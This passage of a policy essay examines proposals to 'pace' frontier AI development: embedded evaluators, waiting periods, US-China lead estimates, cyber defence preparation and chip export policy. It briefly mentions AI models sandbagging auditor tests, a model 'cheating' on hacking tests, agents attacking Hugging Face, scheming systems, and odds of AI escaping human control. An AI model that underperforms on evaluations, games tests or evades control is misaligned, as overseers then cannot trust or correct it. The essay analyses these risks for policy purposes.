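In November he went further and outlined a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Companies would have to assess their risks, submit to tests and audits, admit outside evaluators, limit how fast they use AI to build better AI, and keep to a slower overall pace. He still rejects a complete stop, because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first and because he expects great benefits from the technology. He also believes companies can build AI safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise.

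The word "pacing" had already spread through the industry by then. Before the September essay, employees of every leading American AI company had signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, names Amodei among the signatories, along with the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind. The letter asked Washington to back work with other countries on the technology and institutions that a deliberate slowdown of automated AI research would require. More than 1,300 people signed, according to Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*

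The signatories asked for the ability to slow down rather than an immediate slowdown. Fist and Khan, of the Institute for Progress, identify three claims behind the request: that companies are close to automating AI research, that doing so would be dangerous, and that having the option to slow down is a good response. They take these claims seriously without being sure of them, and recommend preparations that would have little downside if the danger turned out to be exaggerated.

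### How a slowdown would work

Embedded evaluators are outside specialists who work inside an AI company with access much like an employee's. They would check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and examine models during and after training. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators place in banks. Without them, nobody outside a company could tell whether it had slowed down. Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September to let embedded evaluators in, and in October Anthropic agreed to let METR assess its models and safety practices.

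The speed limit would require a company that finished training a new frontier model to wait before using it to make future models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* reports that Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The wait would give people time to study the model for hidden faults, which it could otherwise pass on to its successor.

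Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, with an exemption for safety work. It also moved the start of its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data, from November to January. Amodei said that no incident had caused this delay of at least six weeks, and that the company would extend it if its safety and security work was not far enough along by January. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models.

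*How to pace the US frontier*, a tentative set of proposals that the AI Futures Project drafted in about a week, contains stronger measures. The government could make companies use all their compute to serve customers, which would stop frontier training almost at once. A milder rule would reserve 70 per cent of compute for customers and 25 per cent for safety research, leaving 5 per cent for making models more capable. Companies would have to publish most of the code and results from their safety compute. A company that secretly used that compute to improve its products would then be doing research that its competitors could read, so auditors would not have to decide which experiments count as safety.

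Another of the group's proposals would let companies use only models at least nine months old in AI research. At three generations a year, researchers would be using models two or three generations behind the newest. The rule is far stricter than Amodei's wait, and it would make companies release models to the public before using them in their own research.

### Why one company can't spend the country's lead

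A company that slows down alone can give up only its lead over its nearest rival, usually another American company, before it falls behind. Suppose Anthropic were two months ahead of Google and nine months ahead of the best Chinese lab. If Anthropic gave up three months, the United States would still be seven months ahead of China, because Google would be. But Google would then have the strongest and most dangerous model, and Anthropic's caution would not apply to it.

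This danger is real because the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, as Amodei wrote in November. In the weeks around Anthropic's delay, Google released four Gemini 4 models. Repeating Anthropic's 14-day wait for three generations a year would delay the company by at most 42 days, but a company that alone waited the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants for everyone could soon lose its place at the front.

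In June 2026 Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* quoted a critic, Giansiracusa, who saw "zero chance" of a slowdown because Elon Musk would never join one. Three months later Musk replied to Amodei's essay with "Dario is right". OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace itself, and Parekh (2026), in *'All Together Now' in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon's 'Blip 3.0'*, also counts the heads of Google DeepMind and Microsoft as supporters. Jensen Huang had dissented two days before the essay appeared. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan. Altman promised to match only its commitment on evaluators.

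#### The antitrust obstacle

The labs cannot simply agree among themselves to wait, because the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Companies that jointly hold back products risk prosecution, and customers can sue them for three times their losses.

Good intentions are a weak defence against an antitrust charge. In 1978 the Supreme Court refused to let a society of engineers defend its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids led to unsafe buildings. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of conspiring to hold back pollution controls, and they settled the case. A pact among AI labs to delay their next models would also be an agreement between rivals to slow down a technology. Amodei concedes that some useful kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support.

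Each company may still decide on its own to slow down, and may announce that decision. Companies may also lobby Congress together for a law, and obeying a law that applies to all of them would not be a conspiracy. The government could help before such a law passes. The Justice Department can tell companies in advance whether it would challenge a particular plan, and the Defense Production Act lets the president approve voluntary agreements, which then have some protection from antitrust suits. Common testing standards are easier to defend in an antitrust case than common delays because they do not reduce what companies sell.

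A law would also keep labs from losing ground to their nearest American rivals when they slow down. If every American lab had to wait 75 days, their order would stay roughly the same, and the delay would use up part of the US lead over China. As Amodei noted in 2025, Congress can bind all American companies, but nobody can bind both the United States and China.

### What a 75-day wait would cost

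Suppose American labs are nine months ahead of Chinese labs and produce three generations of models a year, and a law imposes a 75-day wait on each generation. The lead and the pace are made-up numbers, and 75 days is the middle of Amodei's range. Suppose also, for now, that Chinese labs keep their present pace whatever American labs do.

If no work on the next generation can begin until the wait ends, each generation takes 197 days instead of 122. Three generations then take 225 days (7.4 months) longer, which leaves a lead of only 1.6 months. The lead runs out during the fourth generation, about two years after the law takes effect. In the first 12 months it shrinks by about 4.6 months, not 7.4, because the wait keeps a lab from completing three generations in a year.

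The delays add up in full only if a lab can do nothing useful without its newest model. Under Amodei's rule, engineers could continue with the previous one. If the new model would let them work *s* times as fast as the old one, a wait of *W* days costs

delay = *W* × (1 − 1/*s*).

METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. At present, even a lab that gave up all AI help during the wait would lose only about half the progress it would otherwise make in that time. A lab that gave up only its newest model and kept using the previous one should lose less.

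| What happens during each 75-day wait | Delay per generation | Delay over three generations | Lead left out of nine months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work stops | 75 days | 7.4 months | 1.6 months |
| Work goes at half speed | 37.5 days | 3.7 months | 5.3 months |
| Work goes at four-fifths speed | 15 days | 1.5 months | 7.5 months |
| The lab would have spent the time on testing anyway | None | None | 9 months |

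The rule slows labs more as *s* rises, so it slows them most when AI does most of the work of building AI. Someone who doubts that self-improvement will have much effect should therefore expect the rule to slow labs only a little. AI Futures Project makes this point about its nine-month rule, which it hopes might win over sceptics.

### How well anyone can measure the lead

In Amodei's example, the United States spends a quarter of its lead, which is six weeks to three months if the lead is six to 12 months. Anthropic's delay happens to fall at the bottom of that range, although the company gave up its own lead, not the country's.

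Epoch AI puts the average gap between American and Chinese models at seven months, and the low end of its range at four. If Washington relied on that average and spent five months of its lead on safety when the true lead was four, Chinese labs would move ahead. Companies also keep their strongest models in house, so neither country sees the other's best work. AI Futures Project proposes that auditors test unreleased models at American companies. It warns that a company might train a model to do badly on those tests, though it thinks auditors could usually detect this. But no American auditor has access to unreleased models at a Chinese lab.

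Officials could reduce the danger by using up the lead a little at a time and letting companies speed up again if a Chinese lab came close. This is more practical than the model gap alone would suggest, because American companies would still have many times as many chips as their Chinese rivals after a slowdown and could quickly return them to research. But the plan depends on officials noticing in time that a Chinese lab is catching up.

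### Whether companies will really slow down

Anthropic has given up some of its lead before. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei wrote in October that the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". But a company that withholds a model from customers can still use it to build the next one.

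Tech Trenches, a newsletter on the software industry, is sceptical about the new delay because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when pretraining starts. Anthropic had already listed the delay among the risks to investors in its 26 October filing for a stock-market listing. Eleven days after the shares began trading, the same delay was presented as evidence of the company's caution. The newsletter accepts that something was probably postponed, because a false statement in a prospectus has legal consequences. It also notes that Anthropic released three new models between 22 September and 9 November, so the products it sells arrived on schedule.

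The 14-day wait has a similar weakness, because Anthropic exempts safety work and decides for itself which work qualifies. The best argument for having evaluators inside the company is that they could check both the dates and the exemption. The value of any promise to slow down therefore depends on how much those evaluators can see.

### What researchers gain from extra months

*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, an essay an Anthropic employee wrote in a personal capacity, argues that safety progress takes time and that developers need enough time at each stage to make the next one safe. Some of this work is hard to speed up. Researchers have to train models in order to study how training changes them, and the Hugging Face attack suggests that some faults appear only after many agents have worked together for days.

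Anthropic says the delay allowed it to move staff to security and monitoring, and to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. There is no comparable count of progress on alignment. Extra time would also achieve little if a company kept its best people and most of its chips on the next product.

A six-month slowdown could be worth much more at some times than at others. AI Futures Project wants to slow down most when AI systems are very capable, because they are then both more dangerous and more useful as research assistants. It criticises its own compute rule for yielding most of the extra time too early. Amodei's comparison with bacteria raises the same problem, since by 2028 the models of 2026 may look like poor subjects for study too.

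The group therefore recommends slowing down sharply when AI can fully automate software engineering. Its members' median forecasts for when that will happen range from 2027 to 2030. They disagree about whether to slow down aggressively today, but all favour trying milder rules now so that regulators and companies learn how to apply them.

They also give an example of what the time might be worth. At full speed, going from fully automated coding to AI that outperforms the best human experts at almost everything might take 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance that AI permanently escapes human control. A regime that capped each company's risk might reduce that chance to 40 per cent while keeping the United States ahead. The group says it is highly uncertain about the inputs and offers the numbers only as an illustration.

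The suggested cap on risk is about 1 per cent a month for each of three companies, which adds up to 40 per cent in about 17 months. If the slowdown stretched the dangerous period to 30 months, the same cap would allow a total risk of nearly 60 per cent. Slowing down reduces the total only if the monthly risk falls by a larger factor than the number of months grows, so regulators would have to tighten the cap as the period got longer.

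### Whether Chinese labs would catch up

Chinese labs stay within six or seven months of American ones partly by following them. A ChinaTalk article estimated in December 2026 that they would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not follow. When the leaders slow down, the followers also slow down because they have less to learn from. The article concludes that restrictions on how American labs work would erase a good part of the lead but probably not all of it.

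AI Futures Project reaches a similar result by a different method. It estimates that the American lead is four to eight months and that China would need about a year to catch up if American progress stopped completely. This implies that Chinese labs working alone would progress at one-third to two-thirds of American labs' current pace. A six-month American halt would therefore cut the lead in half, by two to four months. In the worked example, if Chinese labs lost half as much time as American labs, the United States would still be more than five months ahead after three generations, even under the strictest reading of the 75-day wait.

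In the first months of a slowdown, Chinese labs would lose less than this, because they could still learn from American models already on sale. Their loss also depends on how much they are copying when the slowdown begins. If Anthropic's new defences against distillation hold, Chinese labs will lose little when American progress slows, and the lead will shrink by nearly the full length of the delay. But the lead would be longer to begin with, perhaps 13 months, so Washington would have more time to use for safety.

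Companies can hide a model's reasoning from distillers more easily than its actions. When Claude writes software on a customer's computer, the customer sees the code and the steps Claude took to write it. In ChinaTalk's view, coding is where Chinese labs have learned the most from American models and are closest to them. An American slowdown in coding models would therefore probably slow Chinese ones too, and coding is the ability that matters most for AI that builds AI.

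ChinaTalk also considers a policy in which labs keep improving their models but wait longer to release each one. If Chinese labs gain six months by following American models, an extra six months of secrecy would take away about as much time as it seems to give them, so the true gap between American and Chinese labs would probably stay the same or widen. The delay would allow more testing before release, but it would not slow the research that worries Amodei most.

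Theft could change all of these estimates. According to AI Futures Project, American companies are far from able to keep out a determined state's hackers. If the companies race to build a very powerful model, China might steal a copy soon afterwards. A company that slowed down and improved its security could end up with a larger lead once models reach the level of ability where a lead matters most.

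### A plan for one to twelve months

Safety researchers have begun to sort strategies by how much time developers will have. SmarterX, a company that offers AI training, summarises some of the alternatives in *AI 2040*, a scenario by AI Futures Project. Under Plan A, governments cooperate on a slowdown that each can verify; under Plan B, an American-led coalition competes with China; and under Plan C, the leader uses its lead to work on safety. *AI 2040* recommends Plan A, in which American and Chinese action postpones superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, from 2030 to 2040. That delay is longer than any one country's lead could allow.

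Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control untrustworthy AI, helped write a technical roadmap for Plan C. *Distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* summarises it. The roadmap assumes a responsible company that is one to 12 months ahead and willing to slow down for several months, and advises it to save most of its lead.

The company would first prepare, until AI made its research labour about three times as productive. It would then use AI heavily for safety work while guarding against systems that might be scheming against it. It would pause when the systems could, if trustworthy, take over both AI research and safety research, and use most of its remaining lead to make them trustworthy. It would keep some of the lead because the AI systems that took over the work would need time too, before less careful competitors caught up.

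METR's finding that AI nearly doubles the pace of improvement at Anthropic suggests that the company is near the end of the preparation phase or past it. But the pace of improvement is different from labour productivity, since a shortage of chips can hold back progress even when labour is three times as productive. Either way, under the roadmap the long pause would come later than Anthropic's six weeks, which gives some support to saving the lead for now.

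The roadmap makes an exception for a company with poor security. If Chinese labs advance mainly by stealing American models and methods, slowing down early gives up almost none of the lead, and American companies could slow to the pace China would keep on its own. The roadmap describes AI escaping human control as "arguably the most likely outcome" even if a company follows the plan, because a few months is so little time. Real companies, it predicts, will probably behave less sensibly than the plan recommends.

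### Who should set the pace

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, thinks Amodei asks for too little. He supports evaluators, audits and a law that leaves the states free to go further, but he doubts the rules would have any force, because a company could write a risk report that satisfies the law and reveals nothing. He says Anthropic already has one safety document for a California law and another that it actually follows. He also reports that evaluators have not received the full access Amodei promised, partly because companies want to protect trade secrets.

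Mowshowitz believes the American lead is larger than Amodei allows, which makes fear of China a weaker reason to reject a pause. The estimates of how much Chinese labs depend on American progress tend to support him. He also wants Amodei to say whether he would support a pause that included every country. Amodei answers demands for a halt by saying that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely, but Mowshowitz sees no explanation of how the company would know it had reached that point.

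In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) objects to the people in charge. He accepts that Amodei is sincere but argues that each of Amodei's proposals benefits Anthropic, which can drop them when they become inconvenient. Karpf also asks who would pay the evaluators. If they earned far less than the engineers they worked beside, they would soon apply for jobs at the company, but if the industry's backers paid them well, they would no longer be independent. He compares the evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the books of the energy company Enron before it collapsed. Bank supervisors are effective, he says, because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines.

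That argument is strong against voluntary evaluators but weaker against evaluators required by law. Amodei's September essay already called on governments to require them, and his November proposals, which came two months after Karpf wrote, would write that requirement into law. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, makes the opposite complaint in Freedom Bunker's article. He says that Amodei has no plan for keeping the officials who would control the brake honest, and that large labs with many lawyers would end up writing the rules.

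The choice of mechanism affects both complaints. An official can punish a disfavoured company more easily under a rule that depends on a judgement about risk than under one that sets a number of days or a share of compute. AI Futures Project prefers risk limits in principle, but admits that a fixed compute rule is harder for a malicious government to abuse. A 75-day wait is blunt, but outsiders could check fairly easily whether the government had applied it equally.

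### Beijing and the White House

Chinese leaders could see the plan as a form of containment. Amodei asks China to cooperate on safety while urging Washington to keep the export controls and to stop Chinese labs from copying American models. American companies can slow down safely only as long as China stays behind. Amodei is open about this, and he can fairly reply that a slowdown would burden American companies most, and that in 2025 he said he would be happy for DeepSeek to copy Anthropic's safety methods. Chinese leaders would still have little reason to help preserve a lead that the plan uses against them, so Washington cannot count on China to slow down when deciding how much of the lead to spend on safety.

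President Trump objects to slowing down. The Associated Press reported in September 2026 that he had vowed never to "stifle" AI, and he said that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes". The same month, he and six technology companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which, according to Amodei, advocates steps similar to embedded evaluators. The evidence on Chinese labs suggests that their speed depends partly on that of American labs, which Trump's braking metaphor does not account for.

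Democrats will take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, as Parekh notes, so a bill with a waiting period may get a hearing. The president could veto it, and Congress would then need a two-thirds majority in each house to override him. Without such a law, each American lab decides for itself how long to wait.

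## Preparing defences before comparable AI spreads

Waiting periods can make American models safer, but they don't protect hospitals from models built elsewhere. If a Chinese lab publishes a model that can break into computer networks, criminals can download it whatever rules American labs follow. Some researchers therefore want hospitals, power companies, software makers and the armed forces to use the American lead to prepare their defences.

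### The adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, called the gap between the best models and the widely available ones an "adaptation buffer". She argued that the best models show what criminals and terrorists will soon be able to do, which gives everyone else some time to prepare.

The preparation period for a capability is the time between when it first appears in a guarded model and when it first appears in an open-weight one. A guarded model stays on its developer's servers, where the developer can watch for misuse and cut off customers. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone can download, change and run the model. The developer can't take it back, and users can often undo the training that makes it refuse harmful requests.

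Toner argues that chip controls suit a frontier target, such as limiting who can build the best model in the world, because the largest training runs need hundreds of thousands of chips. They are much less suited to limiting access to a fixed capability, such as the ability to help a novice attack a power grid, because the cost of reaching any fixed level falls quickly once someone has reached it. She compares this to a world in which the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking until inspectors had to watch everyone with a large plot of land. She thinks that trying to keep dangerous AI from criminals forever would lead to the same kind of surveillance and would still fail.

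Shortly before she named the idea, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* to reduce the harm that a capability does once it has spread, because controlling its spread becomes harder as the number of developers grows.

Toner sees two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can delay open releases, and researchers can forecast dangerous capabilities earlier so that work on defences starts sooner. She admits that very fast progress might leave too little time for either. She also limits the argument to misuse by people, because societies have no experience of adapting to machines that escape human control.

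### How long the preparation period lasts

Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones in general ability by an average of four months since January 2026. The lag is somewhat longer for cyber skills. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the cyber lag in July in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, using 70 short tasks and some simulated networks, one of which requires a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

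GLM-5.2, which Zhipu published in June, matched four-month-old American models on the short tasks but got only as far on the 32-step attack as a model nearly seven months older. DeepSeek's V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks and did worse on the long attack than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a seven-month-old model that was not at the cyber frontier. AISI puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025, but V4-Pro's result suggests the upper figure may be too low for long attacks. The simulated networks also had no defenders, so the test is better for comparing models than for predicting real break-ins.

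Later estimates are similar. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, put Zhipu's next model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind in October. A Lyptus Research study estimated a gap of 5.7 months, according to The Decoder.

A half-year lead is much shorter than the compute gap suggests, since that gap equals two to four years of growth in chips. Followers learn from the leaders' models, and an attacker needs chips only to run a finished model. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, models that fit on a consumer graphics card match frontier models within a year or less, so an attacker can then do without controlled chips.

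A sudden jump by the leader can lengthen the time open models take to catch up. Epoch AI places Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, about seven months ahead of the trend in cyber ability. At the usual lag, open models would have matched it between August and November. If they instead stay on their own trend, they will take seven months longer, matching it between March and June 2027. The later range looks more likely, since GLM-5.3 was out by September and a lag of six or seven months would put it level with models released before Mythos Preview. But AISI declined to predict whether open models would repeat the jump.

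Some evidence suggests a shorter wait. In November the testing company Vals had models try to break into simulated company networks. The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей* reports that an open DeepSeek model completed 73 per cent of the tasks and OpenAI's restricted Daybreak model 81 per cent. An attack with DeepSeek cost two or three dollars. We can't tell from two tests how many months the eight-point gap represents.

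Developers can also limit a model's dangerous capabilities. When Moonshot, a Beijing lab, announced its open Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, it said it had removed cyber-related data from training. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that, by the company's own unverified figures, the model scored 81.0 per cent on a hacking test, against 90.5 per cent for a version without the precautions. The model still beat its predecessor, so filtering may delay a capability by less than one generation of models.

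### Early access for defenders

In April, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations under Project Glasswing so that they could search their own software for flaws. *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* (Davison, 2026) reports more than 10,000 flaws found by early June. By the end of July, the partners had found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. The figures come from Anthropic's survey of some of its partners, and the company thinks the true impact is at least five times as high.

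In October Anthropic replaced Glasswing with three tiers of access. Security teams and operators of critical infrastructure can apply for the lowest tier. The least restricted tier is for a small group, which the US government helps vet, that tests systems such as power grids and flight controls. OpenAI likewise limits its Daybreak model to trusted partners.

Early access is the most direct use of the preparation period, and probably the best-developed one. But the wider programme opened six months after Glasswing began, which is about the usual lag before comparable AI spreads. A power company that joined in October could therefore count on time to prepare only if Mythos Preview was unusually far ahead.

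In July 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged GLM-5.2 "still significantly less capable than the strongest closed U.S. models" on cyber tasks. Uren (2026) was therefore premature in arguing a month earlier that open-weight models had made the debate over restricting Mythos moot. Restriction provided some months that were useful to anyone with access. Washington has less influence over when that period ends, because the White House's voluntary reviews of frontier models leave out open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

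### Screening DNA orders

Many companies that sell custom DNA to laboratories check who the customer is and compare each order with the genes of dangerous viruses and toxins. Toner lists this screening among the defences worth expanding, along with stocks of protective equipment, better disease monitoring, and vaccines that work against many germs.

Screening suits a short preparation period because the software already exists and a government could require it within months. The US government has instead moved away from requiring it. The Biden administration wrote rules that would have made federally funded researchers buy only from suppliers that screen. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to replace those rules within 90 days, and they missed the deadline.

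The delay was serious because, according to Toner, models in 2025 were already close to helping novices create known pathogens. At the lags that Epoch AI and AISI measured, open models would have caught up with those models well before the end of 2026.

Screening also has to keep improving. In October 2025 Microsoft researchers reported that AI tools could redesign known toxins so that screening software missed many of them. They had told suppliers about the problem before publishing, and updated software caught most of the redesigned toxins. This was a small-scale adaptation buffer, and it worked because the handful of suppliers involved could all install the fix.

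### Protecting weights and limiting distillation

A thief who copies a guarded model's weights has the model immediately, so defenders lose their remaining time to prepare against him. Companies can make theft slower as well as harder by limiting outgoing traffic from the servers that hold the weights. A model with three trillion parameters takes up about three terabytes at one byte per parameter. With a limit of ten megabytes a second, copying it would take about three and a half days, and security staff would have that long to notice. Anthropic introduced limits of this kind in 2025.

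Such limits don't stop an employee who carries out a disk, or a state that has already compromised the hardware. The research organisation RAND judged in 2024 that labs would need help from national security agencies to withstand the most capable states, and expected the work to take years. Security for model weights has to be in place before a dangerous model exists, because it can't be built in the six months after.

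Limits on distillation work faster, because a company can block accounts the same day. Restricting access also helps, since a distiller can learn little from a model that only 50 vetted organisations can use. The Institute for Progress estimates that distillation removes about half of a potential 13-month American lead. Blocking it completely could therefore roughly double the time to prepare for capabilities that reach the public through Chinese open models, though some copying will continue. A column in the Hindustan Times cites a Reuters report that renewed controls on chips and distillation were slowing Chinese progress within weeks, but that is too soon to know whether the slowdown will last.

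### Adoption by the armed forces

Bresnick (2026), in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, calls export controls "a delaying tactic that buys the Pentagon time". He draws on a Georgetown University study of thousands of Chinese military procurement documents. The Chinese armed forces are asking for AI that picks out targets, coordinates drone swarms, tracks submarines and advises commanders, partly to make up for inexperienced officers. Many orders are small and have short deadlines, which suggests the military is trying out many ideas cheaply.

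Controls delay these projects unevenly. Running large language models for a headquarters takes advanced chips, but recognising a ship in a photograph may not. DeepSeek also appears repeatedly in the procurement documents, so the Chinese military can use civilian models that are only months behind. Bresnick wants American forces to use the time to protect themselves against AI-assisted surveillance, prepare for false information and manipulated data, and experiment with AI of their own.

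Chhabra (2025) told the Senate in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* that the United States could lead in models and still lose its advantage by adopting them too slowly. Chhabra heads national security work at Anthropic, which sells to the government, but the point doesn't depend on who supplies the models. A Pentagon strategy of January 2026 called for the armed forces to have new models within 30 days of public release. That is fast enough to use most of a six-month lead in software, but decoys, hardened radios and new sensors go through a budget process that usually takes two years or more.

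In February the Pentagon also narrowed its choice of suppliers by declaring Anthropic a supply-chain risk, after the company refused to let the military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Whichever side was right, a military that can't use models from one of the leading labs benefits less from the country's lead in AI.

### Old software in hospitals and power stations

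Suppose a defender finds a flaw in the old Windows computer that controls a hospital scanner. Someone has to write a fix, the hospital has to test it, and the scanner has to be shut down while staff install it. AI speeds up finding the flaw and writing the fix. It helps much less with testing and installation, because a bad update can crash a system and many updates require downtime (Axios, *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours*, 2026).

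Publishing a fix also shows attackers where the flaw was. They can compare the old and new versions of the software to find what changed, then attack users who haven't updated. This work used to require scarce experts. When Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 21 recent patches for the core of Windows, it built eight complete attacks that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. Axios reports that the slowest took 5.7 hours.

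Open models can already do some of this. In October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had built working attacks, at about 1,000 dollars each, from Firefox fixes that developers had published but not yet sent to users. The skill may not carry over fully to a scanner's software. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) describes tests in which the model looked for planted flaws in open-source code. Memorised code played a part in about 80 per cent of the successful runs that the testers examined, and few models will have memorised a medical device's private code.

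Real attackers are also quick. Digital Today cites one flaw that they exploited within 20 hours of disclosure and another that they exploited within ten. The many fixes that early access produces could therefore leave organisations that are slow to install them worse off than before. Many of the 129,000 flaws are probably in the partners' own online services, which the partners can fix without any action by customers, but the rest add to the updates that organisations such as hospitals have to install.

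Hospitals can be slow to install even free security fixes. Microsoft published a fix 59 days before the WannaCry attack of 2017, but Britain's National Audit Office found that the attack still affected at least 81 of 236 English health trusts, and that most of the infected machines ran a version of Windows for which the fix was available. For critical systems, rules give American grid operators 35 days to assess a fix and another 35 to install it or write a plan for managing the risk. Such a plan can delay installation until the next planned shutdown.

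The timings in this table are rough judgements, but they show which defences fit into half a year.

| Defence | Time needed | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic updates on office computers | Weeks | Testing |
| Offline backups, and practice in working without computers | One to three months | Staff time |
| Cutting old devices off from the internet and the rest of the network | Three to six months | Finding out which devices are connected |
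| Updating control systems in a power station | Up to a year or two | Waiting for a shutdown |
| Replacing scanners and controllers that their makers no longer support | Five to ten years | Money |

Since 2023 American law has required makers of new connected medical devices to plan for security updates, but hospitals keep such equipment for a decade or more. Isolating older devices is the realistic goal. A hospital could run an open model on its own computers to find out which devices are most exposed. Hugging Face used the open model GLM-5.2 defensively during the attack by OpenAI's agents in July. Henry Papadatos of the non-profit SaferAI thinks such examples overstate the benefit, because hospitals can't change their tactics in a week as ransomware gangs can.

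Outside help is also scarce. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes a wave of critical flaws in October 2026 that strained the specialists who respond to attacks, though Lambert takes the extra work as a sign that the system is functioning. The federal agency that advises hospitals and utilities on cybersecurity lost about a third of its staff in 2025. If a hospital started isolating its old devices in December 2026 and needed six months, it would finish in June 2027, at the end of the period in which an open model as good as Mythos Preview seems likely to appear.

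## Using the lead to bargain with China

If the Chinese government stopped its companies from publishing models that can break into hospital networks, hospitals would gain time that no patching programme could give them. Washington could ask for such a promise while China is short of chips. So far the Trump administration has mostly used the lead to sell China access to chips in return for money, trade concessions and the hope that China will stay dependent on American technology. Amodei and others would rather use it to negotiate mutual restraint, with American labs slowing down if Chinese labs accept limits that both sides can check. These policies conflict because every chip sold to China shrinks the lead that would let American labs slow down without falling behind.

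### The H20 and the 15 per cent

In April 2025 Washington told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20, a weakened chip designed to comply with the 2023 rules. Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter before the ban, and took a $4.5 billion charge for chips and materials it could no longer use. In July the administration promised to grant licences. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the ban as leverage in the trade talks, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked its removal to China's exports of rare-earth magnets.

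In August President Trump said Nvidia and its rival AMD would have to give the government 15 per cent of their revenue from such chip sales in China. Lawyers pointed out that the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and that the Export Control Reform Act forbids fees for licence applications. When Nvidia reported its results later that month, the government still hadn't published a rule for collecting the money.

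Washington lifted its ban on H20 sales as part of a trade deal, but Beijing then discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chips. Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors in the H20, which Nvidia denied, and asked companies to justify their orders. The *Financial Times* reported that Lutnick had offended Chinese leaders by saying that Washington wanted Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. Because of Beijing's pressure, Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth of H20s in the quarter to October 2025.

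### What happened to the H200s

In December 2025 Trump approved sales of the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing power. He announced a payment to the Treasury but no Chinese concession. The government can avoid the ban on export taxes by charging a 25 per cent tariff when the chips enter the United States, because Nvidia has to bring them there from TSMC's factories in Taiwan for testing before it ships them to China. Besides keeping to the cap on volume, exporters had to show that the sales would not reduce supply to American customers, according to The Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026).

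Washington licensed ten Chinese companies to buy H200s, according to a Reuters report carried in AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that each company could apparently buy up to 100,000, but that most of the chips had to stay outside the Chinese mainland. If all ten had the same allowance, Washington had permitted the sale of about a million chips. Chinese officials reportedly planned to let in fewer than 200,000.

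The first deliveries arrived in August, and by November several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 chips. About 600,000 more were sitting in Hong Kong, according to *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, a Reuters report published by CNA.

On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the company had stopped shipping the H200 and related chips to China. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. Nvidia had sold 2.4 billion dollars' worth in the quarter to 25 October, so a 25 per cent tariff would have brought in at most about 600 million. The Hong Kong stockpile, estimated at 600,000 H200s, would be worth far more than those sales, at 12 billion dollars even if each chip sold for only 20,000. Either Nvidia booked many of the stockpile sales in earlier quarters, or it had not yet been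 paid for them, or the estimate of the stockpile is too high.

The halt probably changed little by itself. Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University had noted that China was already refusing most deliveries, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). The stockpile in Hong Kong matters more. An H200 has about the same processing power as an H100, so those chips would raise IFP's estimate of Chinese compute from 4.6 million to 5.2 million H100-equivalents and reduce the American lead from about 6.5-fold to 5.8-fold. Beijing can approve their import at any time unless Washington blocks it first.

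### Whether sales keep China dependent

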